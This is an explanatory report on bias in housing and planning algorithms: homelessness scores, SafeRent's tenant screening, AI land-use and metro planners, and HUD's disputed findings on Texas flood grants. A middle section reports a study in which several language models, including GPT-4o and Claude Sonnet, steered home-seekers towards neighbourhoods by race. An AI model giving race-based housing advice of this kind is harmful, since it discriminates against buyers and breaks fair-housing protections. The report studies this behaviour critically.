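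Some people have too few records for this to work, perhaps because they just moved to the county or have stayed away from services while fleeing a violent partner. Staff ask them a shorter set of VI-SPDAT questions instead, which the developers calibrated so that a score of 10 means a similar risk on both tools. The county uses whichever score is higher, so the back-up questionnaire can raise a client's score but not lower it.

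Before the launch, the county tested the models on past data and commissioned an audit from the consultancy Eticas. The audit found that the models worked consistently across racial groups, according to Cheng and colleagues. But these tests can't show how staff will use a score or who will get a place. Cheng and colleagues therefore studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from January 2018 to March 2022, about a third of them made after the switch. They also calculated the scores the new tool would have given people who applied before it existed.

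| | Black clients, before | White clients, before | Black clients, after | White clients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score | 7.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| Average AHA score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Assessed with back-up questionnaire | – | – | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Got a place in a programme | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

White clients no longer scored higher under the new tool, but the racial gap in who got a housing place did not close. It was 3.1 percentage points before the switch and 3.8 after. Before the switch, a person's AHA score was almost unrelated to whether they got a place, but afterwards high scorers were clearly more likely to get one.

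Most of the remaining gap came from the back-up questionnaire. Among people the county ranked by the AHA alone, Black and white clients got places at similar rates. Among those assessed with the questionnaire, 30.0% of white clients got a place, compared with 15.4% of Black clients. White clients were twice as likely to be given the questionnaire, mainly because the county had less data on them. White clients were also more often chronically homeless or disabled, which can qualify someone for particular programmes whatever their score.

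Only 399 people took the back-up questionnaire, too few to show how much of that difference was unfair. Once the researchers allowed for eligibility, the racial difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because the estimate became less precise. Before the switch, white clients at high risk (an AHA score of 9 or 10) got places more often than Black clients with the same score. Afterwards this gap appeared to close, but the change could be due to chance.

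The pandemic also began a few months before the switch and changed both housing policy and who applied. In this study, a "place" means that a provider enrolled the client, who might still be waiting for housing. The finding is credible partly because it is unflattering to the tool, and one of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, co-wrote the county's technical report on that tool.

#### What jail and hospital records leave out

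The main objection to the AHA is that its target variables record contact with institutions, so they can miss people in great danger. The data would show none of the three harms for a woman who is assaulted in a tent and doesn't go to hospital, or for a man who dies without first going to jail or hospital. Hospital records may also understate Black residents' need, as medical spending did in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

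Jail records may err in the opposite direction. Heavier policing puts more Black people in the jail data, which raises their predicted risk. In a criminal court, that would be a further injustice, but here it raises their priority for housing. This makes the error less worrying, though jail records are still a strange way to measure need.

An important advantage of using records is that the county doesn't have to rely on a frightened person telling a stranger about drugs or abuse. But the objection still applies to Los Angeles, even though it kept its interview. Its researchers chose the points to predict jail bookings and visits to county hospitals, and they measured racial bias against the same events. The 0.7-point gap therefore applies only to predicting recorded harm, and the gap for unrecorded harm is unknown. The Los Angeles target does at least include deaths.

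### SafeRent and applicants with vouchers

Homelessness agencies use scores to find the people with the most problems, while landlords usually use tenant screening scores to avoid them. SafeRent Solutions sells American landlords a score that is supposed to predict how reliable an applicant will be as a tenant.

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had a housing voucher and a long record of paying her rent on time. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and recommended that the landlord reject her application. When she tried to appeal, the management company replied that it could not override the result.

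According to the lawsuit that followed, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, the score relied on eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but did not account for the voucher. SafeRent did not disclose how it weighted the information, so applicants couldn't work out what had counted against them.

A tenant with a housing voucher typically pays about 30% of their income towards rent, and a public agency pays the rest directly to the landlord. If the rent is $2,000 a month and the tenant earns $1,500, the tenant pays $450 and the agency $1,550. An old credit card debt might help predict whether the tenant will pay the $450, but it has no bearing on the agency's $1,550. A landlord could fairly reply that they still rely on the tenant for $450, and that a voucher doesn't prevent damage or disputes with neighbours.

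Louis, another tenant and a local nonprofit sued in federal court in 2022. They argued that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have poor credit records and to use vouchers, so the score had a disparate impact on them. They also relied on a Massachusetts law that protects people who receive housing assistance. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions and that fair housing law did not cover a company that only supplied a score. In 2023 the judge allowed the fair housing claims to continue, though at that stage she had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true.

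The court approved a settlement in the case in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including lawyers' fees. For five years, it also cannot score applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the score for voucher users. The company admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its scores complied with the law.

No court decided whether the score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, or by how much. The courts also never decided whether it predicted missed rent among people with vouchers, which would have been central to SafeRent's defence. The settlement changed what the company may sell, but it is weak evidence of how accurate or biased the score was.

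### Which evidence is strongest?

The four cases measured different things, so a good result in one of them may say nothing about what another one tested.

| System | Score gaps by race | Errors checked against later harm | Who got housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | Measured in several places | Measured in Los Angeles | White clients ahead in Allegheny, Black clients ahead in Los Angeles |
| LA HAT | Estimated from old answers | Estimated from old answers | Not yet known |
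| AHA | White clients' lead disappeared | Tested on past data before launch | Racial gap remained |
| SafeRent | Alleged in court | Never tested in court | Individual refusals |

The best-supported finding is that the VI-SPDAT underestimated the risks Black clients faced compared with white clients. Separate studies found gaps in the same direction, and the Los Angeles test used tens of thousands of assessments and looked at what happened to people afterwards. The next best-supported finding, because it is based on actual decisions, is that the AHA left Allegheny's racial gap in place. The reason the gap remained is less certain. The Los Angeles replacement has promising test results, but nobody has yet shown that it changes who gets a home.

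None of these studies establishes whether better scoring leaves people better off. Allegheny's researchers did not follow people after enrolment, and the Los Angeles researchers predicted harm without testing whether housing the highest scorers prevented more of it. Los Angeles could test this by comparing people just above the new cut-off with people just below it, as Huynh and colleagues did for California's climate funding. If those just above it stayed out of hospital and jail much more often, the city would know the housing prevented harm at that level of risk. It could then repeat the comparison separately for Black, Latino and white clients.

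## Do AI planning agents produce fairer plans?

So far, researchers have tested AI planning agents, which decide where schools, parks or metro lines should go, only in simulations, and the results are mixed. Simulations can't show how the plans would affect real residents, whereas Los Angeles will eventually be able to check its new housing score against what happens to the people it ranks. An agent can spread benefits more evenly if its reward formula includes that goal, but it isn't rewarded for correcting past inequities if the formula ignores them.

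### The claim about reasoning

Yang and colleagues claim in a position paper that reasoning agents can challenge unjust patterns that statistical learning would repeat. They rate both approaches on nine planning tasks and credit only reasoning agents with this ability, but the ratings are based on their own judgement.

The claim has some logic to it. A model trained to predict past repair spending cannot detect that the spending was unfair, but planners can tell a language model in plain words that a district went without repairs and ask it to compensate. However, a model that follows this instruction may not question the records without being asked. Yang and colleagues say that ensuring reasoning systems question historical biases is an open challenge, and they warn that language models can produce reasoning that sounds plausible but is invalid.

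Their proposed agent would study an area, look up similar past cases, draft several proposals and discard any that break a rule. Then comes the evaluation step. For each remaining proposal, the agent would:

1. estimate the effects on equity, sustainability and the economy
2. write an explanation of those effects and the trade-offs between them
3. calculate the value alignment score from the estimated effects
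4. store the explanation alongside the score.

It would then rank the proposals by score and show the ranking to the people involved.

The explanation in the second step does not affect the score in the third. An agent could write that a plan continues decades of neglect and still rank it first, unless the equity estimate also reflected that neglect. Reasoning might help more earlier, when the agent decides which proposals to draft. But the agent also draws on past cases at that stage, so its proposals may repeat old patterns.

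The tests that Yang and colleagues propose for such agents have a similar weakness. One is the Gini coefficient, which does not show who has the long journeys. Another is how often the agent's recommendations agree with human planners' decisions, so an agent that challenged an unjust decision would score lower than one that copied it.

### How Intelli-Planner learns

In *Intelli-Planner*, Yong, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning. They tested it on maps of real neighbourhoods in Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, with 34 to 57 plots to replan in each. Homes stay where they are, and the software decides whether each of the other plots becomes a school, hospital, park, open space, office, business or recreation area.

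First, the language model sets targets. The researchers give it the ages and spending levels of people who live and work in the area, and a preferred style, such as a green residential district with few shops. It replies with the number of schools and hospitals to build and a high, medium or low share of land for every other use.

The software then fills in the plots one at a time:

- A small neural network gives each possible use a probability, based on the plot, its surroundings and the neighbourhood as a whole.
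- The language model recommends three uses for the plot, and the software boosts their probabilities.
- The software picks a use and moves to the next plot.
- It scores the results and adjusts the network, so that choices that led to high scores become more likely.

It repeats this process for 5,000 rounds in each neighbourhood. The total score is the sum of five equally weighted parts: access to services, green space, economic activity, equity and the satisfaction of simulated stakeholders.

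Intelli-Planner is only an indirect test of the claim about reasoning. It prompts a language model for three land uses "without the need to state reasons", so the model's advice comes without a written argument. The model is GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current ones. A newer model might give better advice, but the network would still learn to maximise the same score.

### What the equity score rewards

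The equity part covers schools and hospitals. For each of the two, the score is

E = e^(−(d_max − d_min)/800).

Here d_max is the distance in metres from the most remote residential area to its nearest school (or hospital), and d_min is the same distance for the closest area. Intelli-Planner averages the results for schools and hospitals. A score of 1 means that all residential areas are equally far from their nearest school (or hospital).

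Suppose a neighbourhood is choosing between three school plans:

| Plan | Closest area to a school | Farthest area from a school | Equity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 m | 500 m | 0.61 |
| B | 2,100 m | 2,500 m | 0.61 |
| C | 300 m | 500 m | 0.78 |

Plan B puts everyone two kilometres farther from a school than plan A does, yet it gets the same equity score. Plan C gets a better equity score than plan A because the best-placed area loses some of its advantage, although nobody gains. The range in the clinic example has the same weakness. Intelli-Planner's total score partly offsets this because it includes a service score that counts only facilities within 500 metres of homes, so plan B would lose points there.

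The equity formula does not include income or race, so the score would not change if the richest and poorest areas swapped distances. Spending levels do appear in the first prompt, where they help decide how much land goes to shops, offices and entertainment. The network gets no extra reward for building a school where an earlier government refused to.

### Higher totals, lower equity

Yong and colleagues compared their system, Intelli-Planner, with the existing neighbourhoods, random layouts and four other planning methods. Intelli-Planner had the highest total score in all three cities, but in each city at least one rival had a better equity score.

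| | Beijing | Chicago | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, existing layout | 2.51 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| Total, random layout | 2.59 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Total, Intelli-Planner | 3.63 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Equity, existing layout | 0.199 | 0.485 | 0.479 |
| Equity, Intelli-Planner | 0.451 | 0.689 | 0.592 |
| Equity, best rival | 0.531 | 0.738 | 0.815 |
| Best rival on equity | Simulated annealing | Reinforcement learning alone | Language model alone |

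Simulated annealing is a decades-old search method that tries one change after another and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. In Madrid, it was compared with PUP-MA, in which a language model chooses the use of each plot.

The scores are easier to interpret as distances. If the gap were the same for schools and hospitals, it would be about 590 metres between the closest and farthest areas in Madrid's existing layout. Intelli-Planner would cut it to 420 metres, and PUP-MA to 160.

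Intelli-Planner has the highest total score despite these gaps because equity is only one of five equally weighted parts. If equity counted about 1.4 times as much as each other part, PUP-MA's finished plan would have the higher total in Madrid. The rival with the best equity score would overtake Intelli-Planner if equity counted about 2.4 times as much in Chicago and 4.7 times as much in Beijing. Intelli-Planner might still win with those weights, because it would have learned different plans. Which method is best overall therefore depends on the weights, and nobody in the three neighbourhoods chose them.

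The total score is also a doubtful measure of a good neighbourhood, because random layouts scored higher than the existing one in all three cities. Yong and colleagues reasonably suggest that plans from decades ago may not fit current goals, but if placing hospitals and offices at random raises the score, it must leave out much of what makes a neighbourhood good. Intelli-Planner's 27% to 45% lead over the existing layouts is therefore weak evidence that it plans better than people do.

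The results slightly favor language models. PUP-MA, which relies on one for every decision, ranked first on equity in Madrid and second in the other two cities. This may only mean that it was better at spreading out schools and hospitals. The equity measure doesn't account for who lives where, so the result can't show that PUP-MA corrected an unjust pattern.

### What a fairer reward costs

Earlier planning software often had no equity reward. In 2023, Zheng, Lin and others published a reinforcement-learning planner that took land uses in a fixed order and learned where to put each one. According to Yong and colleagues, it scored plans on access to services and green space but not on equity.

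Lyu and colleagues' 2022 tool, IF-City, left the design to people. It showed planners which types of resident were losing out, explained why and suggested changes to the buildings. In a small study, practising planners used it on a New York neighbourhood and managed to find and reduce inequality. But the tool derived its resident types from social media location data, so people who rarely post may not have had a type of their own.

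Transport researchers have gone further in building fairness into the reward. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Smart Transportation Without Neurons*, trained an agent to add a metro line in Xi'an and another in Amsterdam. The agent picks a starting point on a grid of the city, then extends the line one square at a time in any of eight directions until it runs out of money or stations. The researchers divided each city's squares into five groups by house price and tried different rewards:

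- One counts all the travel demand that the line serves.
- Two use a weighted sum of the five groups' benefits, designed to make them more equal. One of these pushes harder towards equality than the other.
- One counts only demand from the group with the lowest house prices. The researchers base it on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first.

The first reward served the most demand but favoured areas with expensive homes, especially in Amsterdam, where such homes dominate the centre. The equality rewards spread the benefits more evenly, though the stronger one served less total demand. In Xi'an, where rich and poor areas are more mixed, the Rawlsian reward helped other groups too. In Amsterdam, it produced a line that mainly served poorer areas in the south-east.

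These results are good evidence that the reward determines who benefits. An instruction to count poorer areas' trips was enough to make the agent favour those areas, without any written reasoning. But the Xi'an data come from a month of mobile phone locations, so they record only journeys people already made. If residents of a badly connected district had given up on distant jobs, none of the rewards would count the journeys they would otherwise have made.

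Michailidis and colleagues also compared their method, which stores a value for each direction at each location in a table, with a neural network. With the Rawlsian reward, lines planned with the table served on average 11% less demand from the poorest areas in Xi'an and 16% less in Amsterdam than lines planned with the network. But planners can look up in the table why a line turned where it did, so the table is easier to audit.

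They do not report how much less total demand the fairer lines served. For the same two cities, the 2024 paper *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* reports total demand separately from a Gini coefficient, which here compares the share of each group's demand that a line serves, so readers can at least see the trade-off.

Teusch and Keszöcze give clearer figures in their comparison of station plans, though none of their seven methods uses machine learning. These are the Chicago results for the trips they used to choose a plan. Each figure is the combined distance to and from stations that 90% of trips did not exceed.

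| Chicago plan | All trips | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance for all trips | 1,272 m | 11,547 m |
| Second-best for the worst-served group | 1,347 m | 1,757 m |
| Best for the worst-served group | 1,442 m | 1,735 m |

The third plan's overall figure is 170 metres, or 13%, higher than the first plan's, but its figure for the worst-served group is almost 10 kilometres lower. The second plan achieves nearly the same cut while adding only 75 metres to the overall figure. The 22-metre difference between the second and third plans for the worst-served group is too small to be reliable, so a city could sensibly choose the second. In Porto, one plan was best on both measures, so protecting the worst-served group did not raise the overall figure.

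A fairly placed transit line may still benefit some commuters more than others. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos simulated commuters on test networks that included a simplified Amsterdam metro. The commuters adapted to new routes at different speeds, partly because some had better information. Expanding a network could make travel both more efficient and more unequal, because fast learners took advantage of new routes before others adapted. A city might therefore need to help people learn about a new line as well as put it in the right place.

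### Simulated residents as judges

GPT-3.5 produces Intelli-Planner's satisfaction score by playing a city resident, a government department and a developer. In each role, it rates the plan from "poor" to "very good". The resident's prompt gives no age, income or race, so one generic person represents all residents. That person's rating has the same weight as the developer's, which is based on a prompt about commercial value.

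This score decides the result in Chicago. Without it, reinforcement learning alone would have come out fractionally ahead of Intelli-Planner, by 3.459 to 3.457.

Other systems simulate more people. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes planning systems in which simulated residents comment on a proposal and another agent revises it. The paper presents this as a way to make planning more inclusive, because the simulation can represent many kinds of people. Whether it does so depends on whether the simulated residents' comments resemble those of real people.

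Yong and colleagues checked their simulated ratings with people. Across 50 samples, GPT-3.5 agreed exactly with planning experts 84% of the time and with ordinary residents 86% of the time. These rates are high, but the sample is small. The researchers also seem to have asked people whether they endorsed the model's reasons, and it is easier to agree with a plausible reason than to arrive at the same rating independently. The researchers don't report whether agreement differed between richer and poorer residents.

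In a harder test, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared language models with real respondents in an affordable-housing experiment. The models matched people on one average comparison, but they got the patterns within subgroups wrong, and their answers varied too little inside each group. The paper concludes that models can help test a survey before it goes to people but cannot replace the residents a policy affects. These subgroup errors are a serious problem for equity because a simulation could predict average support correctly and still miss the one group that would lose out.

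#### How real residents disagree

Residents of Montréal rated photographs of their city's streets for a project called Street Review. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, reports that interviews with 28 people produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street welcoming or unwelcoming. The project grouped these descriptions under accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. Twelve people then rated 20 streets, first alone and then after discussion in small groups.

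In Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), different social groups rated the same street differently. People agreed more about some easily visible features than about whether a street felt inclusive. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, partly because they noticed new details or reinterpreted the question, but some disagreement remained. A single simulated resident can't reproduce these disagreements or the way discussion changes them.

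Street Review also used a model to extend the ratings to about 45,000 street images. The model predicts separate scores for six groups, so planners can see where groups disagree rather than only an average. It explained 89% of the variation in ratings not used in training, but its training data came from only 120 images and 12 raters, too few to represent six groups across a whole city. Photographs also rarely show harassment or heavy policing, which may be why someone avoids a street.

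In a related workshop, residents compared pairs of AI-generated pictures of public spaces. They chose "neutral" in 52% of the 2,100 comparisons, often because the pictures looked alike or left out something they needed to know. Intelli-Planner's simulated stakeholders cannot choose "neutral", so the software gets a rating even when a real resident would say there is too little information to judge.

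Language models can also help planners consult real people, which leaves the judgement to residents. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), participants discussed a proposal for their city with two AI guides, one that explained the facts and one that helped them clarify their own views. Approval averaged 84% across six aspects of the proposal. According to the paper, the proposal was uncontroversial, so it is unclear how well the guides would work in a dispute over, say, where to put a homeless shelter.

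### Do language models steer people by race?

A planning agent built on a language model may also reproduce the model's biases about who should live where. The most direct evidence comes from testing housing advice for steering, which means directing people to different neighbourhoods because of their race and is forbidden by the US Fair Housing Act. In 2024, Liu, So, Hosoi and D'Ignazio found that GPT-4 tended to direct Black and white home-seekers to areas where their own race was the majority.

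*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended that test to seven models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Grok 2. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. Their method is based on how fair housing groups test estate agents, by sending buyers who differ in race but want the same thing.

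Each request asked for five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. It described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or left race out. Some requests gave no other details, and others added a preference, such as a short commute or a safe area for a family. A third version told the model to work out the buyer's priorities first. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, producing 20,160 responses, and checked whether a model recommended an area more often when more of its residents shared the buyer's race.

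In all four cities, when the request mentioned only race, at least one model steered Black buyers towards Black areas, and at least one steered white buyers towards white areas. The same happened to Hispanic buyers everywhere except Houston. Adding a preference usually increased the number of models that steered, so a test that only changes the buyer's race could miss much of the problem.

The clearest case was Chicago, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet recommended mostly Black areas on the South Side to Black buyers looking for a family home. Many of these areas had low incomes and high unemployment. For other buyers with the same request, the models recommended mainly better-off areas on the North Side. This is stronger evidence that race affected the recommendations than the finding that white buyers got white areas, because a model might recommend those areas to almost anyone. For example,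 GPT-4's suggestions for buyers whose race wasn't stated were closest to those for white buyers.

The pattern varied by city. Requests that focused on budget and distance produced little steering outside Houston. In Houston, adding a preference reversed the usual pattern, and models steered Black buyers away from Black areas. Telling a model to work out the buyer's priorities first often weakened the steering of Black buyers. For Hispanic buyers, this instruction removed the steering in Chicago but led models to steer them away from Hispanic areas in New York and Houston. A prompt that fixes the problem in one city may therefore cause a different one elsewhere.

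These tests asked models to advise buyers, not to decide where to build anything. But Intelli-Planner's first prompt also describes the local population and asks what the area needs. If a model interprets "a good place for a family" differently depending on race, it might also recommend different facilities for Black and white neighbourhoods with the same needs. Researchers could test this by changing only the racial make-up in such a prompt.

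### What remains untested in real use

All seven models in the steering study date from 2024 or early 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, which may steer less or more. Samad and colleagues also stated the buyer's race outright and switched off internet access. Real users rarely announce their race, but a chatbot may infer it from a name or an earlier conversation. People can now search Zillow's property listings inside ChatGPT, which the study did not test.

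Official planning tools have a similar gap. The government could test the English house-extension tool for bias by submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name or neighbourhood and comparing the recommendations. It could then check whether officers correct any differences.

Testing the claim by Yang and colleagues would take another experiment. Researchers could give a reasoning agent and a statistical model the same drain reports from Beacon and Eastfield, where the damage was equal but Eastfield's residents reported problems more slowly. An agent that challenges unjust patterns should request inspections in Eastfield without being told that the reports are misleading.

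## When does a neutral formula discriminate?

Suppose Eastfield's residents sued their city over the drains. The city had divided its repairs by counting reports, without considering race. If Eastfield were mostly Black and Beacon mostly white, the residents could argue, as the Road Home homeowners did, that the count had a disparate impact. They would not need to prove that anyone at city hall meant to harm them, but they would need more than the gap between 40 repairs and 20.

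### The three-step test

US courts developed the test for such claims, and the federal housing department, HUD, wrote a version of it into a regulation in 2013:

1. The challengers must show that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
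3. If the defendant does so, the challengers can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

Eastfield's residents would first show that counting reports had produced the gap. The city might answer that it needs a cheap way to find blocked drains. The residents could then point out that correcting the counts for slow reporting would cost little.

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, according to *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, a notice from the national council of state housing agencies (NCSHA). The case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, was about how a state ranks projects. Texas awards federal tax credits to developers who build homes for people on low incomes. A Dallas nonprofit complained that the state kept the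 city segregated by giving too many credits to developments in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few to developments in white suburbs. From 1999 to 2008, the state approved credits for 49.7% of the non-elderly homes proposed in areas less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% of those proposed in areas at least 90% white.

The court allowed this kind of claim by five votes to four, but the majority required challengers to identify the policy that caused a statistical gap and said courts should not push agencies towards racial quotas. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Texas had broken the law. A district judge dismissed the case in 2016 because the nonprofit had not shown which specific policy caused the gap.

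The effect of a single criterion is easier to test when the points formula is published, because anyone with the applications can remove that criterion and recalculate the ranking. With a predictive model, challengers would need to retrain it without the suspect variable, and other variables might then act as proxies for it. Tenants who challenge a commercial score such as SafeRent's may not even know which variables it uses.

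### How Texas scored flood projects after Hurricane Harvey

In 2019 HUD granted Texas $4.3 billion to protect places that recent disasters had hit, including Hurricane Harvey in 2017. The Texas General Land Office, which distributes the state's disaster money, planned to award about half of it in a two-round competition among cities, counties and other public bodies. Reviewers scored the applications with a points formula that involved no machine learning:

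| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Disaster risk of the county (composite index) | 10 |
| Social vulnerability index | 10 |
| Property value per head | 10 |
| At least half of beneficiaries on low or moderate incomes | 20 |
| Project type appears in a local plan | 5 |
| Management capacity | 15 |
| Beneficiaries as a share of the applicant's population | 10 |
| Cost per beneficiary | 15 |
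| Money from other sources | 5 |
| Mitigation and resilience measures | 5 |
| **Total** | **105** |

A project needed at least 65 points and could get at most $100 million. The land office announced about $1 billion of first-round awards in May 2021. Houston and Harris County had together asked for $1.3 billion and won nothing, while four smaller places in the county won a total of $90 million. The county as a whole had 51% of the eligible residents and got 9% of the money.

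Texas Housers, which campaigns for low-income housing, and Northeast Action Collective, whose members live in mostly Black and Hispanic parts of Houston and Harris County, complained to HUD. HUD then reached three different conclusions about the same formula. Its *Letter Finding Noncompliance with Title VI and Section 109* (2022) concluded that the formula had an unjustified disparate impact. (Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race discrimination in federally funded programmes.) HUD's *Supplemental Letter of Findings of Noncompliance* (2025), issued five days before President Biden left office, found that Texas had also discriminated intentionally. HUD's *Letter of Determination and Finding of Compliance* later withdrew both findings and cleared the state.

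The published copy of the withdrawal is undated, but it cites a federal rule of 10 December 2025. HUD announced the closure on 28 January 2026, according to The Real Deal's *HUD rescinds “politically motivated” probe into discrimination at Texas General Land Office* (2026). Texas Housers (2026) gives the date as 29 January. The same regional director's name appears on all three letters.

#### Few points for need

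The social vulnerability index and disaster risk were each worth only 10 of the 105 points, and together they made up 19% of the total. In earlier versions, the land office had considered giving each of them 30%. Management capacity was worth 15 points, more than either.

The vulnerability index gives equal weight to 29 variables, including the Black and Hispanic shares of the population. When HUD asked how the plan considered racial and ethnic groups, the land office pointed to this index. The office later testified, as HUD reported in 2025, that it had no analysis showing whether high scores coincided with where minority residents lived. Even if they did, the Black and Hispanic population shares would each have controlled only about a third of a point.

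Two experts hired by the land office warned in January 2020 that the disaster index did not measure coastal flooding, and that other hazards such as hail and wildfire could outweigh repeated flood damage. Harris County still ranked in the top tenth of the state for risk and received 10 points, the maximum.

The 20 points for serving people on low and moderate incomes were all or nothing. A project in which 80% of beneficiaries had low or moderate incomes scored the same as one in which 51% did.

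#### Two contests for unequal populations

The land office also split the first round into two contests of about $500 million each. One was for the areas HUD had designated as hardest hit ("federal areas" in the table), which included Houston. The other was for 29 more counties, mostly inland, that the state had added because the presidential disaster declaration for Harvey covered them.

| | Federal areas | State-added areas |
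|---|---|---|
| Eligible residents | 8.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Money available per resident | $62 | $458 |
| Applications funded | 30 of 158 | 50 of 66 |
| Lowest winning score | 78 | 65.27 |
| Share of all eligible white residents | 84% | 16% |
| Share of all eligible Hispanic residents | 89% | 11% |
| Share of all eligible Black residents | 93% | 7% |

Because these shares differ by race, the geographic rule produces a racial gap. The average amount available per Black resident was 0.93 × $62 + 0.07 × $458 = $90. The same calculation gives about $105 per Hispanic resident and $125 per white resident.

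The split also changed who won. Among applicants who scored between 65.27 and 78 points, 64 in the federal areas got nothing, while 33 in the state-added areas won funding. HUD calculated in 2022 that about eight more projects from the federal areas would have won if all applicants had competed together, including one from the Harris County Flood Control District and one from the city of Beaumont.

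#### Dividing by the size of the city

The criterion that favoured small places was a simple fraction:

points = 10 × (people who benefit ÷ people who live in the applicant's jurisdiction).

The land office awarded points for the share of an applicant's population that a project would benefit. Iola, a town of 379 people, got 10 points for a project that would benefit all of them. Houston got almost none for a drainage project for 8,845 people in Kashmere Gardens, a mostly Black neighbourhood, because they were a small share of the whole city's population.

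| Applicant | Beneficiaries | Population | Points under the rule | Cost per beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iola | 379 | 379 | 10 | about $29,000 |
| Pasadena | 49,315 | 154,193 | 3.2 | $959 |
| Harris County Flood Control District | nearly 800,000 | about 4.7 million | 1.7 | at most about $125 in grant money |
| Houston, for Kashmere Gardens | 8,845 | about 2.3 million | 0.04 | about $10,600 |

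HUD put the Kashmere Gardens score at 0.37 points in both 2022 and 2025, but its own account of the rule gives 10 × 8,845 ÷ 2,300,000, or about 0.04. HUD's other examples do fit the rule. A project for 1,000 people in a town of 10,000 gets 1 point, and the flood control district's reported score of 1.68 matches its share of the county's population. Most likely, someone copied the percentage of Houston's residents who would benefit, roughly 0.37%, as if it were the points. The discrepancy barely matters to the argument, since Iola leads by more than nine and a half points either way.

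Houston could not have done much better with a different project. Funded projects cost about $1,600 per beneficiary on average, so the $100 million limit would pay for a typical project serving about 62,500 people. Such a project would earn Houston 0.27 points. Only one of the 67 applications from places with more than 100,000 residents won, and it came from Pasadena, an industrial city in Harris County.

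### What HUD's letters disagree about

#### Facts

HUD did not dispute the point table, the split or the populations when it cleared Texas. But its letters conflict on whether the state had told HUD about the split before HUD approved the state's plan. In 2025, HUD wrote that the land office never explicitly disclosed the split, but in the later letter it wrote that the plan's proposed budget showed it. The plan is public, so a court could settle this by reading it.

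HUD's approval of the plan would be weak evidence for Texas in any case. Its programme office could reject a plan only if it was "substantially incomplete", and in 2020 HUD's civil rights staff had recommended rejecting this one.

The other factual dispute is about why Houston lost. When HUD cleared Texas, it blamed the city's expensive projects. Kashmere Gardens would have cost $94 million, and its cost per beneficiary was over six times the average. Even with all 10 points for population, it would barely have reached the 65-point minimum, far below the 78 needed in the federal areas. HUD's argument is a good one for Kashmere Gardens, which shows clearly how the fraction works but would probably have lost even without the fraction.

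High costs account for some of the region's failures, but not the flood control district's. Its project would have benefited nearly 800,000 people, and the grant was limited to $100 million, so it would have used at most about $125 of grant money per person, far less than the $959 per person for Pasadena's winning project. The district's project lost more than 8 points because the county is large.

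#### The comparison

Most of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In 2022, HUD estimated that without the split and the population criterion, more than $300 million would have gone to different projects and nearly a million more people would have benefited, about 600,000 of them minority residents. Nearly four times as many Black residents and more than twice as many Hispanic residents would have benefited. HUD put the gain for minority residents at $40 million to $80 million.

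These estimates are uncertain, as HUD acknowledged, partly because cities choose projects with the scoring rules in mind, and Houston might have proposed others under a different formula. When HUD withdrew the findings, it objected that nobody had explained the $40 million to $80 million range, which the 2025 letter had already left out. It did not address the estimate that nearly four times as many Black residents would have benefited.

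HUD's main objection was that the earlier findings had no benchmark, meaning the racial mix that a fair competition would be expected to serve. It suggested using the population of all the eligible counties and relied on the state's count of 1.5 million beneficiaries:

| Group | Share of residents in eligible counties | Share of beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 36% | about 67% |
| White, not Hispanic | 44% | about 19% |
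| Black, Asian and all others | 20% | about 14% |

On these figures, white residents did not get more than their share, and Hispanic residents got far more than theirs. But the original finding was that Black residents fared worst, and HUD did not count them separately. It included them in a group of 216,000 beneficiaries who were Black, Asian, Pacific Islander, Native American or of another non-white race, and that group is under-represented by HUD's benchmark. Black residents alone made up 13.5% of the eligible population, so they could have received their full share only if they were almost all of the beneficiaries in that group.

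The 1.5 million figure also covers three competitions, including two for areas that flooded in 2015 and 2016. HUD had objected in its 2025 letter that such a total hides what happened in the Harvey contest. The reply was that all three used the same criteria, and that the effect of one programme can be understood only alongside the others. That is a reason to report the combined total, but Texas could also have reported the Harvey figures.

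Officials' figures differ even for the combined total. The Texas Tribune quotes Dawn Buckingham, the state's land commissioner, as saying that two thirds of those who benefited were minorities. The share calculated from the numbers in HUD's letter is about four fifths.

A count of people also doesn't show how much was spent on each person. If Texas had funded only the Pasadena and Iola projects, Iola's residents would have made up less than 1% of the beneficiaries but received 19% of the money. A programme could reach mostly minority residents and still spend far more per person on white residents. To rule that out, Texas would have to publish the amounts spent as well as the number of people served.

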